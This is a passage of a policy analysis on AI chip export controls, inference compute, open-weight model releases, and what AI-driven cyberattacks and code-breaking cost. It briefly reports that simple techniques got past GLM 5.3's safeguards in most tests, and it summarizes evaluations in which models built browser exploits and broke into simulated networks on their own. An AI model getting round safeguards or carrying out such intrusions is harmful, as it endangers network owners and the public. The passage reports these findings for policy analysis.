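At the prices in the Supermicro case, $7 billion would buy about 395,000 H100-equivalents, well over half of the total that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China through 2025.

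The delay in enforcement is more telling than whether Alice Huang was a spy. According to the reports that Rhodium summarizes, the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the bureau. It then waited months to add Megaspeed to the Entity List, which names organizations that exporters may not supply without a license, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others had pressed it to act. The department listed Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on November 23, after the scandal broke.

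If those reports are right, the government had the power to act and evidence that seemed to call for it, but was slow to do so when Nvidia objected, and more inspectors would not have prevented the delay.

### What the November 2026 rule changes

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) calls it the first policy response to the scandal. However, Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026) reported that American officials were already studying how Chinese companies rented chips abroad in August, after the release of Kimi K3. The Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than the bureau, wrote the final text, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence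 Technology* (2026).

The rule requires a license to export or transfer advanced chips when the seller knows they will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that supplies a "significant volume" of computing to certain foreign companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. If a data center starts supplying such companies after buying its chips, its owner or operator also needs a license.

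Operators that were already supplying Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one face restrictions on future exports. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses videos for TikTok users.

A second part requires licenses for nearly all exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American companies are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

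How much of this matters for inference depends on the size of a "significant volume". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, the bureau's measure of arithmetic speed. Rhodium's 2025 paper equates 790 million units with roughly 50,000 H100s, so 12 million units is about 760 H100s.

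The threshold of 760 H100s is far below what a leading developer needs to train a model, and Tencent's Japanese deal is about 50 times that size. But 760 H100s would fill 95 of the eight-chip servers described at the beginning. Based on the earlier figures for Kimi K2.6, those servers have enough memory for about 47,500 short requests at once, or about 2,850 requests of 128,000 tokens.

The threshold also applies to each data center separately unless it is "linked" to others, meaning that they share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers. As written, the rule restricts training more tightly than inference, because inference can easily be divided among a hundred unconnected sites, unlike a training run. A hundred sites just under the threshold would have almost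 76,000 H100s, nearly as much computing as Huawei's campus at Horinger. That many contracts would attract attention, though, and the bureau could lower the threshold.

The bureau's stated aim is somewhat different. The rule's summary refers to stopping Chinese companies from training advanced models, but the background section also mentions running them, and lists weapons development and cyber-espionage among the dangers. Like the rules that allowed the H20, the threshold still doesn't include memory.

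The rule also raises legal doubts. It regulates the movement of chips and treats a new use of them as a transfer, but it does not declare remote access itself an export. According to Wiley's alert, this narrows the 2009 position but does not entirely overturn it. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's claims about earlier deployments contestable. The Remote Access Security Act would give the bureau explicit authority over remote access. Caijing reports that the House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate.

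The rule's effect on rentals is not yet clear, because existing operators still have until February. But access was already tightening before the rule came out. Downing's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026) reports that Nvidia had set its partners a quota of 51% non-Chinese business, and that the black-market price of a B300 rack had risen to $2.8 million. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) summarizes a Reuters story, based on three unnamed sources, that Chinese companies were trying to reserve capacity before the rules changed. If the story is right, these companies expected the controls to have some effect, although under the rule an early reservation gives no protection beyond the 90 days.

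### Controlling models instead of chips

The United States has tried to restrict access to AI models as well as chips. In June 2026 it imposed a license requirement on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. This kind of control can work while the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, because every user has to go through the developer, but it does not restrict access to open-weight models.

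The government's broader attempt to control weights has ended. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created an export category for the weights of some advanced models, but the Trump administration never enforced it, and the November rule formally removed it. American policy toward states that already have good weights, or can download them, now depends almost entirely on restricting access to chips.

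### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Supporters of export controls can point to the size of the American lead in computing. King expects Chinese companies to own less than 5% as much computing as American ones in 2026, and concludes that the controls on sales are broadly working. IFP estimates that, with no chip exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the computing produced in 2026 as China, depending on the kind of arithmetic used to compare the chips. Anthropic, one of the most prominent supporters, argues that the United States has limited time to use its lead. Rhodium expects firm enforcement to roughly double that lead in 2027.

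Jensen Huang argued that tighter controls would only push China to make its own chips sooner, and that selling to China would keep it dependent on American ones. The first claim has some support. Chinese chipmakers gain customers that might otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and those customers have a reason to fix the unreliable software that holds Chinese chips back. TechSpot reports that Chinese companies choose domestic chips for inference partly because they carry fewer geopolitical risks. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese customers have acquired about 1.25 million Ascend 910B and 910C chips since early 2024. Inference is also easier than training on an inferior chip, so China is likely to become self-reliant in inference first.

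The second half is much weaker. IFP answers that American chips would add to China's total rather than replace domestic ones, because Beijing will protect its own industry through purchasing rules whatever Washington does. Two events from 2026 support this. Huawei put off selling AI chips abroad because it couldn't meet demand at home, so more Nvidia sales would probably not have taken many customers from it that year. The H200s in Hong Kong were waiting for Beijing's permission, and a government that holds back hundreds of thousands of chips its companies want is unlikely to let itself become dependent on them.

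Huawei's growth has not yet made up for the chips that the controls keep out of China. Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag behind Nvidia in chip performance and efficiency to the controls, and they expect the Horinger site to remain far behind the largest American site until at least 2028. The controls may well reduce American influence over China's chip industry in the 2030s. For a war in the next few years, however, the number of chips China has now matters more, and the controls have clearly reduced it.

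Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia makes more if it can sell to China. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, which would have less computing to serve customers under tighter controls. American cloud companies benefit from their exemption in the five high-risk countries, where foreign rivals now need licenses to get the same chips. Sacks presented Huang's departure as a victory for Anthropic's allies. These interests are a reason to check each side's figures, but they don't show which side is right.

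### What armed forces can still get

The controls have probably kept China's total computing power well below what the country would have bought in an open market. They are poorly suited to the much harder task of keeping chips from the Chinese armed forces.

A license condition that forbids military use is close to unenforceable because a seller can't tell who uses a chip once it is in China. IAPS argues that Chinese owners can quietly redirect chips, that American exporters can't ensure Chinese cloud companies check their customers, and that nobody outside can monitor what the chips do. It also cites dozens of tenders from the People's Liberation Army for tools built on DeepSeek's models. The tenders show demand for this kind of AI, but not how many chips the army uses to run it.

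The other difficulty is that chips can move from civilian to military use. An army would be unwise to run secret work in a foreign data center, where the operator might inspect it and could cut it off in a crisis. But if ByteDance trains its models in Malaysia, it needs fewer chips at home, and the armed forces can use the ones it frees up. Similarly, if controls halved the number of chips in mainland China, armed forces that had been using 10% of them could keep the same number by taking 20% of what remained, and civilian companies would bear the whole loss.

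Export controls can limit a state's military inference only if they make the country's total computing too small for its military's needs, even when the military has priority. For controls to limit China, its military would have to need something like a million H100-equivalents or more. Russia, Iran and North Korea probably have much less computing, and controls might hold their armed forces below tens of thousands of chips. Controls are less likely to hold them below a few hundred, since a single order on the Chinese black market was for 2,000.

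Rented chips are the easiest to withhold in a war, but most of the ones China uses are probably in Southeast Asian data centers that the American government doesn't run. It can threaten to cut off an operator's supply of new chips, which should persuade a company that plans to expand. An operator that has all the chips it wants, in a country that wishes to stay neutral, would have less reason to comply.

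## What happened after model weights were released or leaked

Since 2023, companies have published the weights of many capable models, and at least one important set has leaked. The files have been easy to get, but finding enough chips to serve everyone who wanted to use the models has been much harder, even for their developers.

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion weights. Meta at first gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, although Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, describes this as a public release. About a week after the announcement, somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and from then on anyone could download them.

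Hobbyists and academic researchers soon had LLaMA running on their own machines. The programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote software that compressed the weights to 4 bits each and ran the smallest version on a MacBook. Another enthusiast got it working on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card, where it took about ten seconds to write each token, or almost three hours for a thousand-token answer. Researchers at Stanford University spent less than $600 training the smallest version to follow instructions.

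The LLaMA leak is good evidence that people can run and adapt a model without a data center. We can learn little from it about the value of chips, because LLaMA could not carry out long tasks reliably, so a thousand copies would have been of little more use to an army than one.

### DeepSeek runs short

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with weights that anyone could use. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. Within ten days, Microsoft and Amazon were both offering R1 from their own data centers. DeepSeek itself ran short of servers in February and for nearly three weeks stopped selling credit to customers who used its models through their own software.

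RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) reports that DeepSeek had Asia's first cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100s, an older model of chip, which it bought before the export controls. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, still called the embargo on high-end chips its main constraint.

The same thing happened with DeepSeek's next major model, V4, which it published in two versions on April 24, 2026. According to DeepSeek, V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for each token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. Song reports in *DeepSeek unveils 1M-context V4 model, open-sources system* that a shortage of high-end computing limited the Pro version from the start. The South China Morning Post adds that DeepSeek expected to have trouble generating enough output until Huawei shipped large numbers of its Ascend 950PR "supernodes", groups of chips with fast links between them, in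 the second half of the year.

DeepSeek used prices to limit demand, though not consistently. At launch, it charged up to 12 times as much for Pro as for Flash, citing the shortage as the reason, according to ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut*. A month later, it made a 75% discount on Pro permanent. Rai (2026) then reported a sharp increase from August 16, with half-price rates outside peak hours, in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*. The launch price in the table is inferred from the size of the discount.

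| Period in 2026 | V4-Pro, price per million output tokens |
|---|---|
| At launch in April | about $3.48 |
| After the 75% cut | $0.87 |
| From August 16, off-peak hours | $1.98 |
| From August 16, peak hours | $3.96 |

A lack of chips alone doesn't easily explain the discount, because a company that can't meet demand at one price doesn't normally cut that price by three quarters. Perhaps new chips or better software gave DeepSeek spare capacity in May and customers used it up by August, or perhaps DeepSeek accepted a shortage to win customers. The August change looks more like rationing. DeepSeek said it wanted "to allocate resources more reasonably", and the half-price hours gave customers a reason to move work to quieter times.

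In November DeepSeek began to limit free users as well. TechNode's *DeepSeek users report chat limits as the service cites capacity constraints* (2026) dates the first complaints to Sunday, November 15. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* reports that some people reached a daily quota in less than two hours and saw a notice that the servers were busy. DeepSeek also cut the longest text a user could enter to about 40,000 characters, at most a few percent of the million tokens that V4 can handle. The company announced nothing, so the evidence comes from users' screens and an unnamed industry insider.

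The insider told Yicai that DeepSeek may have to choose between training, paying customers and free users. It may still have to choose even if it gets more chips from Huawei. Dolphin Research's investment analysis *政策、竞争两头夹击，国模未来看昇腾？* (2026) cites a report that DeepSeek wants to train its next leading model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT, starting as early as the end of 2026. Chips used for that training can't serve users at the same time.

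In the week ending November 15, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 processed 59.2 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, more than any other model. OpenRouter passes requests to many hosts, including DeepSeek itself, and the total doesn't show how much each of them handled. But a customer DeepSeek turned away could get the same model from another company within minutes. The shortage limited DeepSeek's own service much more than the use of its weights.

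### Moonshot's week without new subscribers

Moonshot paused new subscriptions in July 2026, in the week between the launch of Kimi K3 and the release of its weights, when it was almost the only provider of the model. Demand had nearly reached Moonshot's capacity within 48 hours of the launch. Shen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that many users also found K3 noticeably slower than the best American models. The company kept serving existing subscribers and promised to admit new ones in batches.

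AsiaOne's *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026) reports that an analyst at the research firm Omdia agreed that Moonshot had too few chips for the surge, but thought the main reason was probably that it hadn't foreseen how popular K3 would be. A company with plenty of money and no export controls can also misjudge a launch, but a Chinese company can't recover as fast because it has fewer places to buy more chips.

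K3 also needs a lot of computing for each answer. 吕 (2026) reports in *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* that it uses 104 billion active weights per token, more than three times as many as Kimi K2.6. Moonshot had made a better model but could serve it to fewer people on its own chips, much as one would expect from Heim's comparison with factory equipment.

The release of K3's weights on July 27 let other companies run the model on their chips. Moonshot had planned this before the shortage. The launch post from Kimi, its AI service, promised the weights by that date and mentioned work with "inference partners". On release day, Huawei and Alibaba announced support for K3 on their own chips in China, and the hosting companies Nebius, Baseten and Fireworks announced support abroad, according to ifeng's *月之暗面全面开源Kimi K3，30分钟登顶开源社区趋势榜* (2026).

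张 (2026) argues in *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万* that the owners of computing infrastructure gained the most from the release of Kimi K3, because the model is free to download but very hard to run. The headline gives the minimum cost of entry as 2 million, presumably yuan, which is a little under $300,000. Any state with an air force could easily afford that, though most individuals could not.

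### American chips, Chinese models

Much of the computing that runs Chinese models outside China is American. According to *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, Feldgoise and Dohmen, 2026), American companies own data centers full of American-designed chips in the United States and, increasingly, in Latin America, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. They rent capacity to inference providers, which load an open-weight model and charge customers for the tokens it processes. At least 16 providers headquartered outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. NVIDIA promotes its Blackwell chips as a way to run DeepSeek's V4.

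Bresnick and his coauthors worry mainly about business and influence. China can't make enough AI chips for its own companies, so without these data centers its models would spread much more slowly abroad. That seems right, but the figure of 16 counts sellers and doesn't show how many of DeepSeek's tokens come from American chips. A few large hosts may handle nearly all the traffic.

A state that has weights but few chips can pay by the token in this market, without chips or specialist engineers of its own, or rent whole servers and load its own altered version of a model. Either way, it can go from running a few copies to thousands in days, whereas building a data center would take years.

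A state can run open weights on rented servers only as long as the servers' owner allows it. Grogan argues that open weights give a government control over AI "on its own terms", because no vendor can withdraw them. He is right that the weights can't be withdrawn, but a server owner can cut off a state just as a vendor can by closing its account. The state is still better off with open weights, because a customer of a closed model has to satisfy its one developer, while a state with its own copy of K3 can try a dozen hosts in different countries and fall back on a few servers at home.

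Governments can also interfere with this trade. The US rule of November 2026 on rented chips covers large-scale supply to companies from China and other embargoed countries, so a provider may still run a Chinese model for a customer such as a Brazilian bank. Dolphin Research reports that the US Department of Homeland Security has separately barred American software suppliers from building DeepSeek into their products.

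In October 2026 Beijing also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, reports, citing a state-media account, that foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites and apps. The controls would apply to moving the technology onto servers abroad. DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had already registered to release models openly and license them overseas. Dolphin Research puts the threshold for models at two trillion weights, which would cover Kimi K3 but not V4-Pro.

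If Beijing enforces such a rule, it could slow the spread of the largest Chinese models more than any American chip control has. Beijing can't recall K3, which people outside China have had since July. A state that wants to be able to use such models later would be wise to download each good one as it appears. TechNews' *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026) gives the size of K3 as 1.56 terabytes, which would take between five and eleven hours to download at the speeds Discoverer reported for K2.6.

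### Making do with less

Hosts matter less if a smaller model is enough. Ngor Luong, an analyst at the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues in the commission paper *Two Loops* (2026) that open models reduce the computing a country needs to use AI well. Chinese factories and logistics companies can therefore adopt AI widely and collect data from it without the newest chips, and American export controls would do little to stop this.

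Developers can train a smaller model to reproduce a larger one's abilities. DeepSeek used R1's output to train versions with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion weights. At 4 bits per weight, the smallest takes up less than a gigabyte and fits on a phone. The largest takes up 35 GB, so it fits on one H100 with room for caches. Other developers also adapt released models, and Luong counts more than 100,000 derived from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

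Small models are somewhat less capable. According to DeepSeek's notice, V4-Flash comes close to V4-Pro in reasoning and equals it on simple agent tasks, which implies that it does worse on hard ones. At 4 bits per weight, Flash needs about 142 GB, less than a fifth of what Pro needs. A ministry would lose little by using Flash to summarize reports, but might lose a great deal if it wanted an agent to spend a week searching for a way into a well-defended network.

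Luong also compares prices. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although the two scored the same on a combined index of tests. Part of that gap is probably profit margin, as with GPT-5.5.

The design of newer models provides better evidence. Dolphin Research reports that V4.1-Flash has 552 billion weights and a cache of about 890 bytes per token. According to Epoch's figures, Kimi K2.6 needs about 35,000 bytes per token, almost 40 times as many. The table applies these figures to the server of eight H100s described at the beginning, assuming each weight takes half a byte.

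| | Kimi K2.6 | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for weights | 500 GB | 276 GB |
| Memory left for caches | 140 GB | 364 GB |
| Cache for a 128,000-token request | 4.5 GB | 0.11 GB |
| Requests that fit at once | about 30 | about 3,200 |

The limit on arithmetic would probably stop the server from handling anywhere near 3,200 such requests at a useful speed. But memory limits kept long tasks expensive on older chips, and this design removes most of that problem. DeepSeek improved the model again in October, five weeks after its release. According to Dolphin Research, the update cut the cost of a typical agent task from 3.3 yuan to 1.3 but did not improve general reasoning. States that downloaded the update presumably got much of that saving on their own chips.

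The largest open models, by contrast, keep growing. The biggest LLaMA model of 2023 took up about 33 GB when compressed to 4 bits per weight, and Kimi K3 takes up nearly 50 times as much. A holder that always wants to run the best open model therefore needs more hardware each year.

Luong's argument therefore holds for factories and many routine army jobs. Open models lower the number of chips a state needs to get something useful from AI, which matters a great deal to a country with very few. They do less to close the gap between countries, because American companies can run the same models.

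### Customers and armies

DeepSeek and Moonshot ran short of computing power because millions of people wanted to use their models, many of them for free. An army has far fewer users. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimated that 100,000 H200s would let DeepSeek serve over 800 million users a month, or about 8,000 users per chip. At that rate, 250 H200s would be enough for two million soldiers and officials if they used a chatbot about as much as DeepSeek's users do.

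The picture looks similar for the heavier use recorded on OpenRouter. If the week's 59.2 trillion tokens included 25,000 tokens read for every 1,000 written, the middle case in Epoch's calculation, the work would equal that of about 108,000 copies each writing 35 tokens a second nonstop for a week. With shorter prompts it would be about 310,000 copies, and with the longest about 22,000. At Epoch's rates for Kimi K2.6, roughly 2,000 to 5,000 GB200s could do all of this work if it arrived at a steady pace. That is about as much work as one of the world's busiest AI marketplaces got from its most popular model in a week, and a middling power could buy the chips for it if someone would sell them.

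OpenRouter handles only part of DeepSeek's traffic, and requests don't arrive at a steady rate. DeepSeek can offer half-price tokens at night and make free users wait until the next day. A headquarters under attack can't wait for off-peak hours, so it needs enough chips to meet peak demand, and most of them will sit idle or do less urgent work the rest of the time. It also can't send overflow work to a foreign host as freely as a software company can.

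But a government at war, unlike DeepSeek, can shut down public chatbots, postpone training and take over the chips of several companies at once. DeepSeek's November limits were a mild version of this, because they restricted free users while the paid service continued. A government may therefore have all the computing its armed forces ask for, even during a shortage that forces a company to turn away customers.

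How much computing users need depends on what they use AI to do. The 250 H200s that could give two million people a chatbot would run only 350 agents, at the rate of 1.4 agents per H200 in Nvidia's coding test. Keeping one agent at work for each of 100,000 officers would take about 71,000 H200s, or 1,700 GB300s.

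## Tests of how much computing cyberattack and code-breaking need

Researchers have measured how much computing AI agents need to break into computers better than they have for any other job an armed force might give them. An attack on a test system either works or fails, so researchers can repeat it with different models and budgets and count the successes. The tests suggest that one success takes little computing, often no more than a single server can supply. The number of chips starts to matter when an attacker wants thousands of successes within a few days.

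### Six versions of Firefox

GLM 5.3 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. Z.ai trained it specifically to find software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues report that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but they also cite an American government assessment that ranks GLM 5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber work.

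*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of GLM 5.3 on six versions of the Firefox browser, released between September 17 and October 26. The model had up to 48 hours per version to build a web page that would steal a file from the computer of anyone who opened it. It could use only information that was public when each version came out, including security fixes that Firefox's developer, Mozilla, had published but not yet delivered to users. It succeeded against all six, working offline and without human help, for about $1,000 of computing each. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

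The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work in total, including preliminary tests and experiments to build a realistic test environment, or about $17,000 for each of the six versions. An attacker starting from nothing would probably pay between $1,000 and $17,000 for a first exploit (a working attack on a flaw) and closer to $1,000 for each later one. The same job may cost more now because the attacks on the newest versions also relied on a second flaw, which Mozilla fixed on October 27 after Epoch reported it.

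Epoch also spent around $100,000 trying to break into Google's Chrome in a similar way, enough to pay for a hundred Firefox exploits at the lower price, and failed. Ament and colleagues don't treat the failure as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. But it shows that the cost of breaking into one target can be a poor guide to the cost of breaking into another.

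### A signature scheme for $100,000

Code-breaking has a much shorter record. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or software update comes from its supposed sender. HAWK was a candidate to become an American standard for signatures that quantum computers can't forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that one researcher and one model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a way to halve HAWK's effective strength. The model took 60 hours, and its usage cost about $100,000.

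Cryptographers measure a scheme's strength in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work. Halving a strength of 128 bits cuts the work from 2^128 steps, far beyond any computer, to 2^64, which a large data center could manage. An attacker who wanted to forge signatures would still have to do those 2^64 steps, but could do them with ordinary computing rather than an AI model.

Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack exposed no real messages, and its designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). An intelligence agency that found such a weakness in a scheme already in use would presumably keep it secret, and could use it for years after paying for the discovery once. Any state with an intelligence service can afford $100,000, but it would also need a suitable researcher and a model as good as Mythos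 Preview. The cost of one success doesn't show how many other schemes would resist the same effort.

### Simulated networks and token budgets

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the best evidence on how much extra computing helps AI models carry out cyberattacks. It tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks built for practice attacks. An AISI paper, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges. One simulates a company network and takes 32 steps to attack, and the other simulates an industrial control system and takes seven. The researchers varied the number of tokens each model could use. Performance rose with the logarithm of the token budget and showed no sign of leveling off.

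In a related analysis, AISI finds that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling adds five points. Ten times the tokens is 3.3 doublings, so an attacker with a tenth of its rival's budget for each attempt would succeed about 17 percentage points less often. That is a real handicap, but much smaller than a tenfold drop in success. AISI warns that its samples are too small for precise success rates, and that some models use large budgets better than others.

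An attacker can also spend extra tokens on more attempts instead of longer ones. If one attempt has a 30% chance of success, doubling its budget would raise that to 35% in the same illustration, while making two attempts would give a 51% chance of at least one success. The 51% figure assumes that the attempts are independent and that the first failure doesn't alert anyone.

Even a mediocre success rate can be enough to break into a network if the attacker can try repeatedly. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an early version of Mythos Preview captured the 32-step network in three of ten attempts and a later version in six. At the early version's rate, nine attempts give a 96% chance of getting in at least once. At the later version's rate, four attempts give a 97% chance. A few copies of the model could make these attempts in parallel.

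*UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* (The Decoder) reports that in AISI's tests, too, extra computing helped most where an agent could check its own work. On a medical benchmark, all the models stopped improving within the standard budget. Across 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task generally rose with the time the task takes a person, though individual tasks varied a lot.

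The budgets in standard tests are small by military standards. When AISI estimates how long a task models can complete, it limits them to 2.5 million tokens, which would cost at most $10 at Kimi K2.6's price. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that, according to AISI, models without this limit succeed too often for it to calculate an estimate.

### Better models against more copies

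AISI's latest range, Zero Energy, is much harder than the earlier ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that it simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, and that specialists took five months to build it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that the range has stronger security controls and, unlike the earlier company network, no deliberately planted way in.

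| Model | Result on Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved it in all 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved it in all 12 runs |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that apply to customers. Even so, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that such progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

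For this task, the choice of model mattered more than any plausible difference in chips. A state with one server and the newer model would have got in within a day, but the older model failed in every attempt AISI made. A short run of failures doesn't prove that the older model could never succeed. Twelve failures in a row, for instance, would be consistent with a true success rate as high as 22%. Even if the rate were only 1%, 300 independent attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success. Running many copies of a weaker model can therefore sometimes make up for its lower quality, but only if its chance of success is above zero and the defenders tolerate hundreds of attempts.

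AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open models performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. If the shorter gap holds, anyone, including states that rely on open weights, will be able to download a model that can solve Zero Energy by about the middle of 2027.

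### Models under 30 billion weights

Some hostile operations need far less computing than a server of H100s provides. In *Small models, big threats*, RAND researcher Puri (2026) estimated the computing needed for disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes. He based the scale of each campaign on real cases, such as automated disinformation about Brexit, and worked out the text, images and audio an attacker would have to produce. He then measured how much work each item took on a V100, an old Nvidia chip, using only models with fewer than 30 billion weights. Because the details of the campaigns were uncertain, he repeated the calculation over a range of assumptions.

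Ten V100s were enough for every campaign, even at the upper end of Puri's estimates. Together they have only a little more peak speed than one H100, and Puri says a buyer could get them on eBay for a few thousand dollars. He also found that ordinary commercial and scientific uses of AI, such as predicting protein structures, took more computing than any of the campaigns. Export controls strict enough to prevent the campaigns would therefore also stop a lot of legitimate work.

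The study measures the cost of producing material, not whether the material works. Puri acknowledges that models of this size may not yet be good enough for every campaign, though he cites research in which a model with 7 billion weights was more persuasive on politics than a human control group. The historical cases may also understate the task, because people ran those campaigns with limited labor, whereas a state with cheap AI might want to write to every voter individually. Even then, a shortage of convincing accounts might limit the campaign before a shortage of chips did.

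### What has happened outside the tests

If an exploit costs $1,000, attacks should be increasing. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen such an increase since September. The agency says attackers are combining widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to other models. They have exploited only familiar weaknesses, and their tools are noisy enough for defenders to detect easily.

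Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* seems to find the opposite. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed American adults in June and September 2026 and detected no increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident since Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. A third source, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), collects published reports of attacks in which someone states or credibly suspects that the attackers used AI.

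| Source | Period | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman | June to September 2026 | American adults who experienced a cyber incident | No detectable increase |
| NCSC, as reported by Martin | September to November 2026 | AI-assisted attacks seen by a British agency | "A marked rise", with no count |
| *AI Hacking Incidents* | January 2023 to November 17, 2026 | Published reports of AI-assisted attacks | 80 in 2025, 177 so far in 2026 |

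The first two results don't conflict. The polls ended about when the British rise began, and only a few weeks after the release of GLM 5.3. Their respondents were individuals, who would not know about an attack on their employer or on a ministry. Polls can also miss small changes. If each had 1,000 respondents and one in ten reported an incident, a rise of less than about 2.6 percentage points would be within the margin of error.

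The NCSC's own statements are harder to reconcile. At the start of November, officials said that developers were finding many more vulnerabilities but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency announced the marked rise. It may have received new reports in between, or the first statement may have concerned newly found flaws while the attackers in the second were using old ones.

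The 177 reports in 2026 equal an annual rate of about 200, or 2.5 times the total for 2025. AI did some of the attack work itself in 45% of the 2026 cases, compared with 16% in 2025. Some of this growth may reflect greater interest among journalists and security companies, and only 57 of the 289 reports since 2023 have two or more independent publishers. AI ran the attack on its own in 25 cases. These sources describe attackers using AI to do familiar things more cheaply, and none describes anything like a military campaign by thousands of agents at once.

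### One operation and a hundred thousand

The prices give a rough estimate of how many chips are needed. LMSYS's setup for serving DeepSeek's model, described at the beginning, implies a cost of about $2 an hour for each H100. At that rate, $1,000 pays for 500 H100-hours, or a server with eight H100s for about two and a half days. For each success, the table shows how many H100s the same money would rent for the time the work took.

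| Task | Cost | Time | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest run on Zero Energy | $50 | 5.3 hours | 5 |
| One Firefox exploit | $1,000 | up to 48 hours | 10 |
| The attack on HAWK | $100,000 | 60 hours | 830 |

The last figure is probably too high, because the price of a closed model includes profit. It is also the only amount of computing that a small state might struggle to find at short notice, though a state that could wait a month would need only about 70 H100s.

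A state that carried out 100,000 operations at $1,000 each would spend $100 million, about the price of one modern fighter aircraft. The number of chips it would need depends on how fast it wants the work done.

| Time for all 100,000 operations | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| One year | 5,700 |
| 30 days | 69,000 |
| One week | 300,000 |
| Two days | 1 million |

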